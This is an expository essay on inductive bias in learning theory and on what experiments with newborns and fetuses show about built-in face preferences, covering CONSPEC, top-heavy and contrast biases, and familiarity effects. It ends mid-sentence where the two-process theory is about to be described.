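# What infant face perception suggests about inductive biases for robust generalization

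## What is an inductive bias, and why look for one in infants?

Face perception is the ability to find faces, tell them apart, and read cues such as gaze and mood from them. Human infants show the beginnings of it within hours of birth, when they look longer at face-like patterns than at matched controls. During the first year, the faces they see change which differences between faces they notice. Psychologists have argued for decades over how much of this ability infants have before they see any faces. People who build machine-learning systems ask a related question about how much structure a learner needs in advance to keep working in situations unlike the ones it learned from. Both questions are about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well.

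Some such preference is unavoidable. Suppose a learner has seen a hundred pictures of faces, all upright and all from one family, and a hundred pictures of other things. The rule "two dark patches above a third" may fit all two hundred, and so may "something with hair on top". A list of the hundred faces that excludes everything else also fits. These rules classify a bald stranger differently, and the two hundred pictures can't show which rule is correct.

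The computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned this into a general argument in 1980. If a learner rules nothing out in advance, every way of sorting the possible inputs into "yes" and "no" is a candidate. Each example eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. But for any input that was not among the examples, exactly half of the remaining candidates give "yes" and half give "no", because each candidate that gives "yes" can be paired with one that gives "no" and agrees with it on every other input. An unbiased learner can therefore only repeat the labels it has already seen.

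Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible learning problems, every algorithm has the same error on cases outside its training set. An algorithm that beats guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing on others.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with the task of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no attributes: temperature, colour and smell. There are eight possible bowls. If the learner has tasted six, the other two can turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, both wrong in another, and one right in the remaining two. Its average error is therefore one half, even if it always predicts the opposite of the pattern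 so far.

The averaging is also the argument's weakness, because it gives every conceivable labelling equal weight, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) take the objection further in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Real data are mostly simple, meaning that a short computer program could reproduce them, and neural networks also tend towards simple answers. Language models favoured simple number sequences even with random, untrained connections. Image networks did well on spreadsheet data that have no spatial structure, such as records of airline delays. A general preference for simplicity seems to help with many kinds of data, which is a serious argument against the idea that faces, speech and everything else each need their own specialised mechanism. But a preference for simplicity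 is still an inductive bias, so Mitchell's point still holds.

Here, a prior is an inductive bias that is present before the relevant experience. Some biases are not priors because they come from that experience, as when adults best recognize faces from the groups they grew up among. "Built-in" will mean not learned from seeing faces. A built-in bias need not be genetic, since a fetus could have learned it from touch.

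### What a bias buys

Learning theory puts a number on the benefit. Let H be the set of rules a learner is willing to consider. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe fixing such a set before seeing the data as the standard way to give a learner an inductive bias. If H is finite and contains a perfectly correct rule, then a learner that picks any rule fitting all its examples needs

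m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples to be sure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen rule errs on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, credits the formula to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues.

To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

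Suppose ε = δ = 0.05. With 2^20 rules, about a million, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is a little over 337, so the learner needs 338 examples. With 2^8 rules, or 256, it needs 171. Keeping only one rule in about four thousand roughly halves the number of examples needed. Because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of |H|, each halving of H saves only about 14.

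Restricting the rules helps much more when the alternative is no restriction at all. If each picture is described by twenty yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible pictures and 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. The formula then requires some 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of different pictures, so it is no longer useful. This is a numerical version of Mitchell's argument.

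A small H may contain no correct rule, in which case more examples can only lead the learner to the best of its incorrect rules. *Understanding Machine Learning* distinguishes the error caused by restricting H from the error caused by a limited sample. Shrinking H tends to increase the first and reduce the second. Restricting H helps when the rules that remain happen to fit the world.

### When the test cases change

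The calculation assumes that the examples and the later test cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same frequencies. The step from one example to m examples depends on this assumption. If the source changes, ε still applies to the old source but gives no information about the new one.

Inputs or situations are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ systematically from those a system learned from. Robustness is a broader term for maintaining performance when inputs are degraded, altered or taken from a different source. Tests of robustness include foggy images, pencil sketches in place of photographs, and faces in profile after a system has learned from frontal views.

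*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a model's error in use as the sum of its error on the training examples, the gap due to having only finitely many of them, and a term for the change of distribution. More examples from the original source shrink the gap but don't necessarily reduce the last term.

Without assumptions, that term has no useful limit. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if what a learner has extracted from its data helps on some new source, there are infinitely many other sources on which it does worse than ignoring the input. Plausible assumptions may not be enough either. Suppose the right answer for each input is the same in both sources, only the frequency of each input differs, and the two sources look much alike to the learner. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem that the error on the new source can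 still exceed one half, with probability above one half. This can happen because these assumptions don't guarantee that any single rule the learner considers works well on both sources.

Out-of-distribution generalization always needs an assumption about what stays the same. For faces, a natural candidate is the arrangement of eyes above nose above mouth, which survives changes of lighting, distance and hairstyle, though not a surgical mask. Engineers can sometimes assume less because they have data from the new source. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) sorts methods by the data available from that source, which may be labelled examples, unlabelled examples or nothing. An infant about to see its first face in profile has no earlier examples of profiles to learn from.

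A learner can have an excellent bias for the problem it trained on and still go wrong on cases from elsewhere. Goldblum and colleagues note that this difficulty is different from the one posed by the no-free-lunch theorems. If people generalize robustly, they have a workable assumption about what stays the same, which may have come from evolution, early experience, or both.

### Where a bias can sit

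A preference for one generalization over others can enter a learning system at five different points, so the word "bias" is too broad for sorting the evidence.

1. The sensors determine what reaches the learner at all, and in what form.
2. The architecture fixes which computations are easy. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a network for images that applies the same small filters at every position, treats a nose on the left much like a nose on the right.
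3. The initial wiring is the strength of the connections before any learning. It could already favour some pattern, such as two blobs over one.
4. The training signal defines success. A learner rewarded for naming individuals has reason to pick up details that a learner rewarded for telling faces from houses can ignore.
5. The choice and order of data settle what the learner meets, how often and when.

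The sensors are the least obvious source of inductive bias. Wilkinson and Metta (2014), in *Bilateral gain control; an “innate predisposition” for all sorts of things*, simulated an agent whose two eyes look out in parallel and together respond only when both lines of sight hit something at once. Two spots as far apart as the agent's own eyes trigger this response, as does another agent of the same build looking straight back. The simulated agent therefore has a "social" preference although nothing in it represents a face. The simulation shows that such a preference could arise this way, but at the time nobody knew how mature the matching circuitry is in human newborns.

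The entries also affect one another. Suppose a newborn's initial wiring only turns the eyes towards anything roughly face-like. This very small prior changes the data the infant sees, and over thousands of waking hours it could determine what the rest of the brain learns. The looking preference might therefore matter a great deal for later abilities even though it includes none of them.

### Nativists, empiricists and the ground between

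Nativists hold that evolution has equipped infants with mechanisms specifically for faces. Empiricists hold that faces become special through general learning, because infants see so many of them. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (Reynolds and Roth, 2018) reviews the infant literature and describes a slightly different dispute, over whether newborns look at faces because they have a dedicated face detector or because faces happen to suit an immature visual system. The second explanation doesn't fit either position neatly, because general limits on newborn vision are as innate as any detector but aren't specific to faces. Whether a bias is innate and whether it is specific to faces are separate questions, and much of the disagreement comes from conflating them.

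An intermediate position is called "experience-expectant", a term from the psychologist William Greenough and colleagues in 1987. On this view, genes prepare the brain, which then relies on input that practically every member of the species will get, such as patterned light or, in this case, faces, to finish developing. Reynolds and Roth defend a related view, in which many influences combine, including the sheltered conditions of the womb and the newborn's poor eyesight. They think these limits help by giving early experience a regular structure.

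The positions predict different outcomes when experience is abnormal. A strict nativist expects an animal that has never seen a face to prefer faces anyway. A strict empiricist expects heavy early exposure to any other category to have the same effects for that category as early exposure to faces normally has for faces. Someone who holds the experience-expectant view expects lasting damage if the normal input doesn't arrive on time, and much less if the same gap comes later.

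The statistical case for hard-wiring predates most of the relevant experiments. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) divide a learner's expected squared error, leaving aside noise in the data, into bias and variance. Bias is how far the learner's answer, averaged over all the training sets it might have received, lies from the truth. Variance is how much the answer varies from one training set to another. This statistical bias is different from inductive bias. A strong inductive bias lowers variance, and produces statistical bias only if it is wrong for the problem. General-purpose learners reduce both parts of the error to zero, but only as the number of examples goes to infinity.

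Geman and colleagues argued that images vary in so many ways at once that no realistic sample covers the possibilities, so most new images call for extrapolation. General learners extrapolate by continuity or simplicity, which may be nothing like what the task requires. Geman and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy boundary between two classes of points. Given enough examples inside a rectangle, a general learner can trace the wave there. Far outside the rectangle, its boundary settles into a flat line, because nothing in the learner favours waves. The remedy is to build the expectation of waves into the learner.

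They tried this on handwritten numerals, stored as grids of 16 by 16 black or white cells. Their classifier labelled each new numeral by looking at the most similar stored examples. When similarity meant the number of matching cells, it did about as well as a neural network. Then they changed only the measure of similarity, to the amount of stretching and shifting needed to turn one shape into the other, and error fell markedly. They concluded that a perceptual system's important properties must be built in, "perhaps to be tuned later by experience". They also acknowledged that a machine whose representation ignored every change of position and orientation could not tell an upright object from the same object upside down.

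This argument was a poor forecast about machines. Geman and colleagues thought that the feedforward networks of their day were largely inadequate for hard perceptual problems, and that learning generic object recognition from examples was practically infeasible. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks have since replaced hand-designed image features, with one general architecture increasingly used for many kinds of task. Training sets also grew far larger than researchers in 1992 had in mind. The argument about limited samples holds up better for infants, who do not get millions of labelled pictures. But it shows only that a fast learner must have a suitable bias somewhere, not that the bias is a prior about faces or which of the five places it occupies.

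### Why faces make a good test case

Faces let researchers study the question in several ways. The newborn preference for faces appears so soon after birth that there is little time for learning to explain it. Control pictures are easy to make because an upside-down face keeps the same patches of light and dark but loses their usual arrangement. Infants also naturally differ in their experience with faces, and this experience affects which faces they prefer. Reynolds and Roth report that infants of three to four months generally look longer at female faces, but that infants raised mainly by men look longer at male ones. White infants of three months preferred female to male faces when the faces were white, but showed no such preference when the faces were Asian. Researchers can also train a neural network on the same photographs and control everything it sees.

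The drawback of studying faces is that they may be unusual. Infants depend on adults to survive, so evolution is more likely to have prepared them for faces than for most objects. Evidence of a built-in bias toward faces would not show that a similar bias explains why people can recognize furniture in fog or sort objects by shape more than by texture. Claims about robustness in general need evidence from objects too.

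### How researchers test infants

Infants cannot follow instructions or report what they see, so experimenters measure how they look at pictures. In preferential looking, the experimenter shows two pictures side by side, swaps their positions between trials to cancel any habit of looking to one side, and records how long the infant looks at each. With newborns, some experimenters instead move a single picture slowly and measure how far the eyes and head follow it. In habituation, the experimenter repeats one picture until the infant gets bored and its looking time drops, often to half its starting level, and then shows a new picture. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed a difference.

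Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes at the scalp through a cap of electrodes. Averaging the responses to many presentations of one kind of picture gives a waveform with millisecond timing, but its source in the brain is hard to locate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds after neurons become active, and locates the change to within a few millimetres. In vision studies, infants must stay awake, lie still and watch the pictures inside a noisy scanner, so many sessions yield little usable data.

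A difference in looking time shows that infants can tell two pictures apart under those conditions. Equal looking times don't show that they can't, because an infant may see the difference and find both pictures equally interesting. The direction of a difference is also hard to interpret, because infants may look longer at something familiar or something new, and this preference can reverse within a single session. Reynolds and Roth describe a study of infants about 45 hours old who had spent an average of four hours with their mothers. The infants first looked longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, but after repeated showings of the mother's face during the test, they looked longer at the stranger's. Three-month-olds showed the same reversal.

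An infant's preference for a face over a control image also does not show what about the face attracted the infant, because any two pictures differ in several ways at once. Wilkinson and Metta complain that researchers have often interpreted newborn abilities as signs of specialized inborn modules when a simpler mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

The hardest inference is that a trait is built in because newborns show it. Four hours with a mother is already experience, and it was enough to produce a preference. Brain measurements have the same problem. One study in Reynolds and Roth's review used near-infrared light, which can track blood oxygen near the brain's surface, on infants one to five days old. Part of the temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, responded specifically to moving faces, and it responded more strongly the more hours the infant had been alive. Infants who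 had been alive longer had seen more faces, but they had also had more time to mature. Separating the two effects would require controlling everything a newborn sees, which researchers are not allowed to do with human infants.

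## What makes newborns look at faces?

Testing infants soon after birth limits the role of experience. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested forty infants with a median age of nine minutes. They moved head-shaped drawings past each infant, who turned their eyes and head to follow. The infants responded more strongly to a proper face than to a blank head or either of two drawings with the same features scrambled. According to Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks. The infants had therefore seen no whole face before the test, although some may have seen a pair of eyes above a mask. Goren and colleagues took the result as a sign of an unlearned responsiveness to faces.

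Psychologists largely ignored this finding for years, partly because it conflicted with data from older infants. In looking-time tests, one-month-olds looked equally long at intact and scrambled drawings of faces, and two-month-olds preferred the intact ones. Gradual learning would produce that pattern, but not a preference that is present nine minutes after birth and gone by one month. Maurer and Young repeated the experiment in 1983 and confirmed only part of the result. Newborns' eyes followed a face farther than a badly scrambled one but no farther than a mildly scrambled one, and their head turning did not differ.

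### Following a drawing in the first hour

Mark Johnson, John Morton and two colleagues then ran the experiment in two maternity hospitals and reported both attempts in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). In the first, the infant lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor while the experimenter moved a drawing sideways at about five degrees a second. She could see only its unmarked back, so she didn't know which drawing she was holding. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose scored the videotapes. The 24 infants were 37 minutes old on average. Their eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank head through 21. Most of this tracking was a response to any pattern at all, and the correct arrangement added eight degrees.

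The second attempt, with 41 infants between 15 and 69 minutes old, tested what about the face mattered. One drawing showed the full face, and another showed only three dark squares where the eyes and mouth would be. The two controls were the same three squares upside down and a face with intact features in the wrong places. The infants' eyes followed the full face farther than either control. They also followed it slightly farther than the three upright squares, but that difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). They followed the upright squares no farther than the upside-down ones, and head turning again showed no differences.

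Morton and Johnson concluded that infants are born with crude structural information about faces, which they called CONSPEC. They suggested that three dark blobs in the right places might be enough to match it. The data from newborns in their first hour support the idea of inborn information better than the idea that three blobs are enough, since only the detailed drawing clearly beat the controls.

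The preference does not last. To see how it changed with age, the same researchers sat infants in a slowly turning chair, so they had to turn their heads to keep a picture in view. The 38 infants of about five weeks kept their eyes on a face longer than on three other patterns, including the three squares. When the researchers split these infants by age, only the younger half, aged 23 to 30 days, still showed a preference. Infants of 10 and 19 weeks showed none. In ordinary looking tests, by contrast, five-week-olds had no preference, 10-week-olds preferred the face, and 19-week-olds looked at it least, unless its features moved. The newborn preference seems to fade at about the time a different interest in faces begins.

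### Is a face just easy to see?

The simplest alternative to an inborn face template is that newborns look at faces because faces are easy for them to see. Any picture can be rebuilt by adding together striped patterns of different widths and directions. Its amplitude spectrum gives the strength of each pattern, and its phase spectrum gives how the patterns line up. Newborns detect almost nothing finer than two pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle. According to the "sensory hypothesis", infants look at whichever picture has the most strength in the range they can detect, regardless of how the patterns line up. This rule predicts newborns' preferences among checkerboards, bull's-eyes and stripes very well.

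In 1987 the psychologist Kathleen Kleiner tested the hypothesis on 48 infants averaging 1.7 days old. She separated the amplitude and phase spectra of a face drawing and a lattice pattern, then swapped them to create two hybrids. As the hypothesis predicts, infants preferred pictures with the face's amplitudes to pictures with the lattice's, and the face's phases made no difference when the amplitudes came from the lattice. But when both pictures had the face's amplitudes and only one had its phases, infants looked at that one, the original face drawing, 69% of the time. Kleiner later proposed that infants first compare how visible two pictures are, and that structure matters only when visibility is equal.

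A group in Padua tested this revised version in *Face preference at birth* (1996), and Umilta, Simion and Valenza summarize the experiments in *Newborn's Preference for Faces*. The infants were one to six days old and saw two white head shapes side by side, each containing three square blobs. In the first experiment, one head had the blobs where the eyes and mouth would be, and the other had the same arrangement upside down. Turning a pattern upside down leaves its amplitude spectrum unchanged, so the sensory hypothesis predicts no preference. The twenty infants looked at the face-like head for 55.6 seconds on average and at the other for 32.8.

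In the second experiment, eleven infants saw two upside-down patterns, one of which had blobs filled with stripes of the width that newborns see best. They preferred the striped pattern, looking at it for 54.1 seconds and at the other for 23.4. The third experiment set the two preferences against each other. Fifteen infants saw a face-like head with plain blobs beside an upside-down one with striped blobs, and looked longer at the face-like head, for 79.5 seconds compared with 49.1.

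Arrangement can therefore outweigh visibility, which contradicts Kleiner's proposal, but it doesn't always do so. Morton and Johnson mention that a checkerboard designed to be as visible as possible to newborns drew a far greater response than their standard face.

### More in the top half

All these experiments have the same flaw. An upright face has two eyes in its upper half and one mouth in its lower half, so it is also a top-heavy pattern, and an upside-down face is bottom-heavy. Infants with a general preference for top-heavy patterns would behave as the Padua newborns did.

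Some of the same researchers found the flaw. Simion and colleagues showed infants of one to four days pairs of squares containing five small elements that looked nothing like a face. In one pair the elements formed a T and an upside-down T. In every pair, infants preferred the version with more elements at the top. Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, then returned to the head shape with three blobs and separated top-heaviness from resemblance to a face:

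- Sixteen infants saw two lopsided patterns, neither of them face-like. They looked at the one with two blobs above and one below for 53.9 seconds, and at its upside-down counterpart for 37.6.
- Fifteen infants saw the top-heavy lopsided pattern beside a proper face-like one, which was equally top-heavy. They looked at the face-like pattern for 41.1 seconds and at the lopsided one for 34.7, a difference that was not significant.
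- Another fifteen saw a face-like triangle of blobs squeezed into the lower half of the head, beside an upside-down triangle in the upper half. They preferred the upside-down triangle, by 44.2 seconds to 22.9.

The third result is the strongest evidence against a template, because infants preferred the wrong arrangement to the correct one. The second is weaker evidence than it looks. The face-like pattern was slightly ahead, and with fifteen infants, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the preference averages nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The test could easily have missed a small preference for the correct arrangement.

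Turati and colleagues also point out that Kleiner's 1987 experiment has the same flaw, since her face was strongly top-heavy and the hybrid that lost to it was nearly symmetrical. The preference for top-heavy patterns extends to photographs. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, review an experiment in which newborns preferred a photograph of a face with scrambled features, more of them at the top, to one of an unscrambled face.

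Newborns are attracted to another general property of faces besides top-heaviness. A face is wider at the top, where the eyes are, than at the chin, and the Padua group calls this match between outline and contents congruency. In tests with triangles and trapezoids, newborns looked longer at shapes that had more elements at the wider end. Macchi Cassia, Valenza and colleagues (2008), in *Congruency as a Nonspecific Perceptual Property Contributing to Newborns' Face Preference*, found that congruency in patterns unlike faces produced as strong a preference as a face-like arrangement did. In *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* (2004), Turati argued that such general biases are enough to explain the newborn preference, and that specialized face processing develops from them through experience.

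Researchers are less sure why newborns prefer top-heavy patterns. Simion and colleagues suggested that newborns see better in the upper part of the visual field, so elements there stand out. But Turati and colleagues admit that newborns could instead see better in the lower part. If they also like balanced patterns, a pattern would need extra elements at the top to look balanced to them.

These results are compatible with a face template if the template is vague enough for any top-heavy pattern to match it. Turati and colleagues reject this explanation because T-shapes in square frames look nothing like faces. They take more seriously the possibility that newborns have both a face template and general biases that are sometimes stronger. Looking times alone can't rule this out, because a stronger bias would hide the effect of a weak template.

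### Dark eyes on a light face

If newborns simply prefer more elements in the top half, as the top-heavy account holds, it shouldn't matter whether those elements are dark on light or light on dark. Nobody had tested this prediction before 2005. The direction of contrast should matter a great deal for a mechanism that evolved to find faces. Light usually comes from above, which leaves the eye sockets and mouth in shadow, and the pupil and iris are darker than the white of the eye.

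Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, ran five experiments with 105 infants between 13 hours and 7 days old. They first repeated the comparison of upright and upside-down blobs. The infants showed the usual preference for upright when the blobs were black on a white head, but not when they were white on a black head, and the difference between the two conditions was significant. The preference returned when the researchers put a small black square, like a pupil, inside each white blob.

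Photographs gave a similar result. With a normal black-and-white photograph, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at an upright face than at one with its features turned upside down. With a photographic negative, 9 of 15 did, which is close to chance. In the last experiment, 12 infants preferred a woman's face lit from above to the same face lit from below.

Simion and Di Giorgio object that the crucial finding is an absence of preference, which has many possible causes. Reversing the contrast shifts the phase of every stripe pattern that makes up the picture, which may make it harder for a newborn to see. People also tend to see black areas as objects and white areas as background. Simion and Di Giorgio suggest reversing the contrast of non-face pictures to test whether newborns lose interest in those too.

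This objection applies less to the experiment with added pupils. The head was still black and the blobs were still mostly white, yet infants again distinguished upright from upside down, so a black head alone does not keep them from seeing the arrangement. The preference may have returned because the blobs now resembled eyes, or simply because there were dark spots on a light ground. Farroni and colleagues could not decide between an attraction to faces lit from above and an attraction to eyes looking at the infant, and they note that one mechanism could serve both purposes.

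They also undermine much of the dispute by pointing out that there is no independent standard for deciding which of two patterns is the better face, and that adult intuition is a poor guide to what a newborn sees. They propose judging a bias by how well it finds faces in an infant's normal surroundings. By that standard, a top-heavy bias that rarely picks out anything but faces is as much a face detector as a template with eyes and a mouth.

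### Two eyes and no face at all

Wilkinson and Metta's simulated agent prefers other agents because of the spacing of its own eyes. Their model implies that newborns should favour contrast that falls on matching points of the two eyes. Simion and Di Giorgio describe a robot test in which a model that combined two camera views favoured face-like patterns much as newborns do, with a one-camera version as the comparison. The same mechanism would explain why newborns prefer horizontal stripes to vertical ones, and perhaps also why they prefer top-heavy patterns. Simion and Di Giorgio call this explanation promising but say it needs experiments.

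Binocular matching can't be the whole explanation, because newborns looking through only one eye, who can't match two images, still prefer face-like patterns. In the fourth experiment of an older study, Umilta and colleagues tested fifteen newborns this way, presenting a pattern upright or upside down on one side or the other. The infants turned towards the face-like pattern an average of 1.97 times, against 1.60 for the other. The preference appeared only in the outer half of the visual field, which bears on where in the brain it arises. Binocular matching also has trouble explaining the effect of contrast. White blobs on black should line up across the two eyes just as well as black blobs on white, but Farroni's newborns treated them differently. Binocular matching may still strengthen a preference that has another source.

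### Learning in the first days

Nearly all the evidence for the top-heavy and contrast accounts comes from infants who were at least a day old. They had already seen faces, and a few hours with a mother can be enough to produce a preference for her face. Turati and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, with infants liking top-heavy patterns because faces are top-heavy and have become interesting to them.

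Morton and Johnson gave several reasons for doubting that learning explains the preference. If infants learned it, older newborns should show it more strongly. But the correlation between age and preference was −0.20 (not significant) among the 41 infants tested in the first hour or so, and −0.50 (significant) in another sample of twenty infants on their second day. They also cited an experiment in which newborns who had become familiar with a solid object did not treat a flat picture of it as familiar, so seeing the mother's face should not help an infant recognize a drawing of a face.

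These are reasonable arguments, but the first has little bearing on learning that takes only minutes, and newer evidence weakens the second. *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth* (2025) describes an EEG experiment on infants born by planned caesarean, whose carers kept their own faces at a distance where possible. Each infant saw a photograph of one woman for a minute, then that photograph, fifty new faces and a chessboard in random order. The eleven infants in the analysis were about five hours old on average, and their brain responses to the familiar and new faces differed. The result is tentative because only 11 of 23 infants provided enough clean data. The familiar photograph also appeared fifty times during the test, while each new face appeared once, so the infants may have learned it then rather than in the first minute. Either way, the result suggests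 that newborns learn faces quickly.

Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation*, looked for effects of learning in newborns' face preferences. They tested White infants aged two to five days, recruited in France between 2012 and 2015. Each infant saw an adult face and a newborn face. The faces were White for 21 infants and Chinese for 22, and another 23 saw the White faces upside down.

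The first group preferred the adult faces, with an effect size of 0.95 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 is conventionally large. The other two groups showed no preference for either age.

Adult and newborn faces both have eyes above a mouth, more elements at the top and dark features on a lighter surface, which is everything the built-in accounts rely on. Those accounts therefore give no clear reason to prefer adults. If adult faces fit a template better, Chinese adults should have the same advantage over Chinese newborns. An attraction to some visible detail, such as the size or contrast of the eyes, should have survived turning the faces upside down. Familiarity explains all three results, because a White infant in a French maternity ward has mostly seen upright White adults. Damon and colleagues therefore favour learned familiarity over a structural bias or attention to particular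 features.

Earlier work found a similar pattern in older infants. *An adult face bias in infants that is modulated by face race* reports that White infants of 3.5 and 6 months preferred adult to infant faces when the faces were White and upright, but not when they were Asian or upside down. The new experiment shows this effect in the first week of life.

Familiarity does not explain every result, however. *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces* (2005) reports that newborns looked equally at faces of their own and other ethnic groups, which is hard to reconcile with Damon's result. If a few days of exposure made White adults' faces attractive to Damon's newborns, it should also have made them prefer a White face to a Chinese one. Perhaps newborns' sense of the familiar is too coarse to separate faces by race, but then Chinese adults should have seemed familiar too, and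 infants should have preferred them to Chinese newborns.

Sample size may explain part of the conflict. A test with 22 or 23 infants would fail to detect a true preference of half a standard deviation nearly 40% of the time. The infants who saw Chinese faces may also have preferred adults, but less strongly.

The most important limit of Damon and colleagues' experiment is that it offered infants a choice between two faces. Its results bear on which faces newborns prefer, but they don't explain why infants follow a drawn face in the first hour of life, before much learning can have happened. The results also make the first-week experiments harder to interpret. If learned familiarity already affects what infants look at by the second day, the preferences that the Padua group and Farroni's team measured at similar ages could be partly learned too. Psychologists have not settled whether newborns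 have a mechanism for faces, as domain-specific accounts hold, or whether faces benefit from biases that apply to everything, as domain-general accounts hold. *Origins of neonates' face preference* (Dong and Zhang, 2026), a June 2026 editorial, discusses these two kinds of account.

### Testing before birth

A fetus has never seen a face, so a preference for faces before birth could not come from seeing them. In 2017 Vincent Reid and colleagues shone patterns of light through the abdomens of women in the last third of pregnancy and watched the fetuses with ultrasound. The fetuses turned their heads more often towards patterns resembling faces.

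Ronga, Poles and colleagues, in *At First Sight* (2025), repeated the test with a different measure, tracking the lens of the fetus's eye, which shows up brightly on ultrasound. According to Hedrih's news report on the work, *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (2025), they tested 60 fetuses, 20 each at 26, 31 and 37 weeks of gestation. They projected three red dots, either two above one or one above two. Fetuses moved their eyes more often towards the arrangement with two dots on top, and in this study the preference was already present at 26 weeks.

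It is unclear what the fetuses saw. Skin, fat, muscle and the wall of the uterus scatter light, so three sharp dots outside the body become three blurred patches inside it, or perhaps a single glow. Red light penetrates tissue better than other colours, which makes the pattern brighter but not sharper. If the dots merge, a fetus could still detect that one side of the glow is wider or brighter, but it would then be responding to something much less like a face than three distinct dots.

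The controls have a related weakness. As in the early newborn experiments, both patterns contained the same three dots and one was the other upside down, so the preferred pattern was top-heavy as well as face-like. Members of Ronga's team acknowledge in *At First Sight*, an International Congress of Infant Studies post about their work, that they did not compare face-like patterns with other top-heavy patterns. They point to a 2019 EEG study by Marco Buiatti and colleagues, which suggests that the response is specific to face-like arrangements. That study tested newborns, so it doesn't show what fetuses respond to.

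Even a well-established fetal preference for face-like patterns would rule out only learning by sight. The 2025 EEG paper on face recognition proposes that a fetus might learn the layout of a face by touching its own. After birth, the infant could recognize that layout by sight.

### How solid are the results?

The central result has held up in several laboratories. In Maurer and Young's experiment and both of Johnson's, infants in the first hour of life followed a face farther with their eyes than a scrambled one. Macmillan's textbook page *Newborns' preference for faces* also cites a 1999 Canadian study by Catherine Mondloch and colleagues, in which infants averaging 53 minutes old looked more at a face-like pattern. The original finding about head turning did not replicate in Maurer and Young's experiment or in one of Johnson's two.

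Easterbrook and colleagues did not find the preference for following faces in 1999. Turati and colleagues cite another Easterbrook experiment, in which newborns followed a pair of correctly placed eyes as far as a whole face. Several looking-time studies from the 1960s found no preference for still drawings of faces.

These mixed results are unsurprising given the small samples. Carnevali, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Face Processing in Early Development*, tabulate the behavioural studies of infants since 2000. Nearly all the newborn experiments that compared looking times for pairs of pictures had between 6 and 34 infants. Dividing a reported t statistic by the square root of the number of infants gives the size of a preference in standard deviations. This is 0.53 for Farroni's black blobs on a white head and 0.60 for Turati's lopsided patterns. If those estimates are right, an experiment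 with 16 infants would miss the effect 40–50% of the time. The estimates are probably too high, since experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published. The preference for an upright photograph was much larger, at 1.22, which suggests that studies using drawings underestimate how strongly newborns prefer real faces.

Studies also exclude many infants. Farroni and colleagues excluded 44 of 149, mostly because the infant looked almost entirely to one side or did not complete the test. Turati and colleagues excluded 27 of 73. The remaining newborns are calmer and more alert, and nobody knows whether fussy ones have the same preferences. The exclusions make the estimates less precise, but they are unlikely to create a preference for one pattern, because the experimenters swapped the sides on which the patterns appeared.

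### How specific is the bias?

Some researchers think newborns know much more about faces than the arrangement of three blobs. Slater (2002) argues in *Visual perception in the newborn infant* that the inborn representation is considerably detailed, partly because newborns prefer faces that adults find attractive. In Slater (2000), newborns showed this preference when the faces differed in their internal features, so they weren't responding only to hair or outline. Other experiments found that newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones and direct gaze to averted gaze.

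Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the pictures in the eye experiments were not matched for simple visual properties such as the amount of fine detail. In *Is the face-perception system human-specific at birth?*, Di Giorgio, Leo and colleagues paired a human face with a monkey face matched in features, layout and low-level properties. Newborns had no preference, although they could tell the two apart. Replacing the monkey face's eyes with human eyes made no difference either. By three months, infants prefer human faces to monkey faces. They also prefer a face to a scrambled face with more features at the top, so top-heaviness can't explain their preference for faces at that age.

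In behavioural studies, infants in the first days of life turn towards a light, head-sized surface with darker elements on it, especially when more of those elements are near the top. The evidence for this in the first hour is thinner. The bias is much broader than a preference for human faces, although few things an infant normally sees, other than upright faces, fit that description. It is still more specific than a preference for patterns with more elements in the upper half, because reversing light and dark removes it.

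## Where could a newborn's face detector sit, and how would it get there?

Newborns follow a drawn face within an hour of birth, stop doing so at around a month, and begin to prefer faces in ordinary looking tests at about two months. Morton and Johnson explained this gap by proposing that two mechanisms in different parts of the brain are responsible. Their two-process theory drew on Gabriel Horn's research on imprinting, the learning by which a chick comes to follow its mother, as Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2015) recount in *The two-process theory of face processing*. According to the theory, development runs like this:

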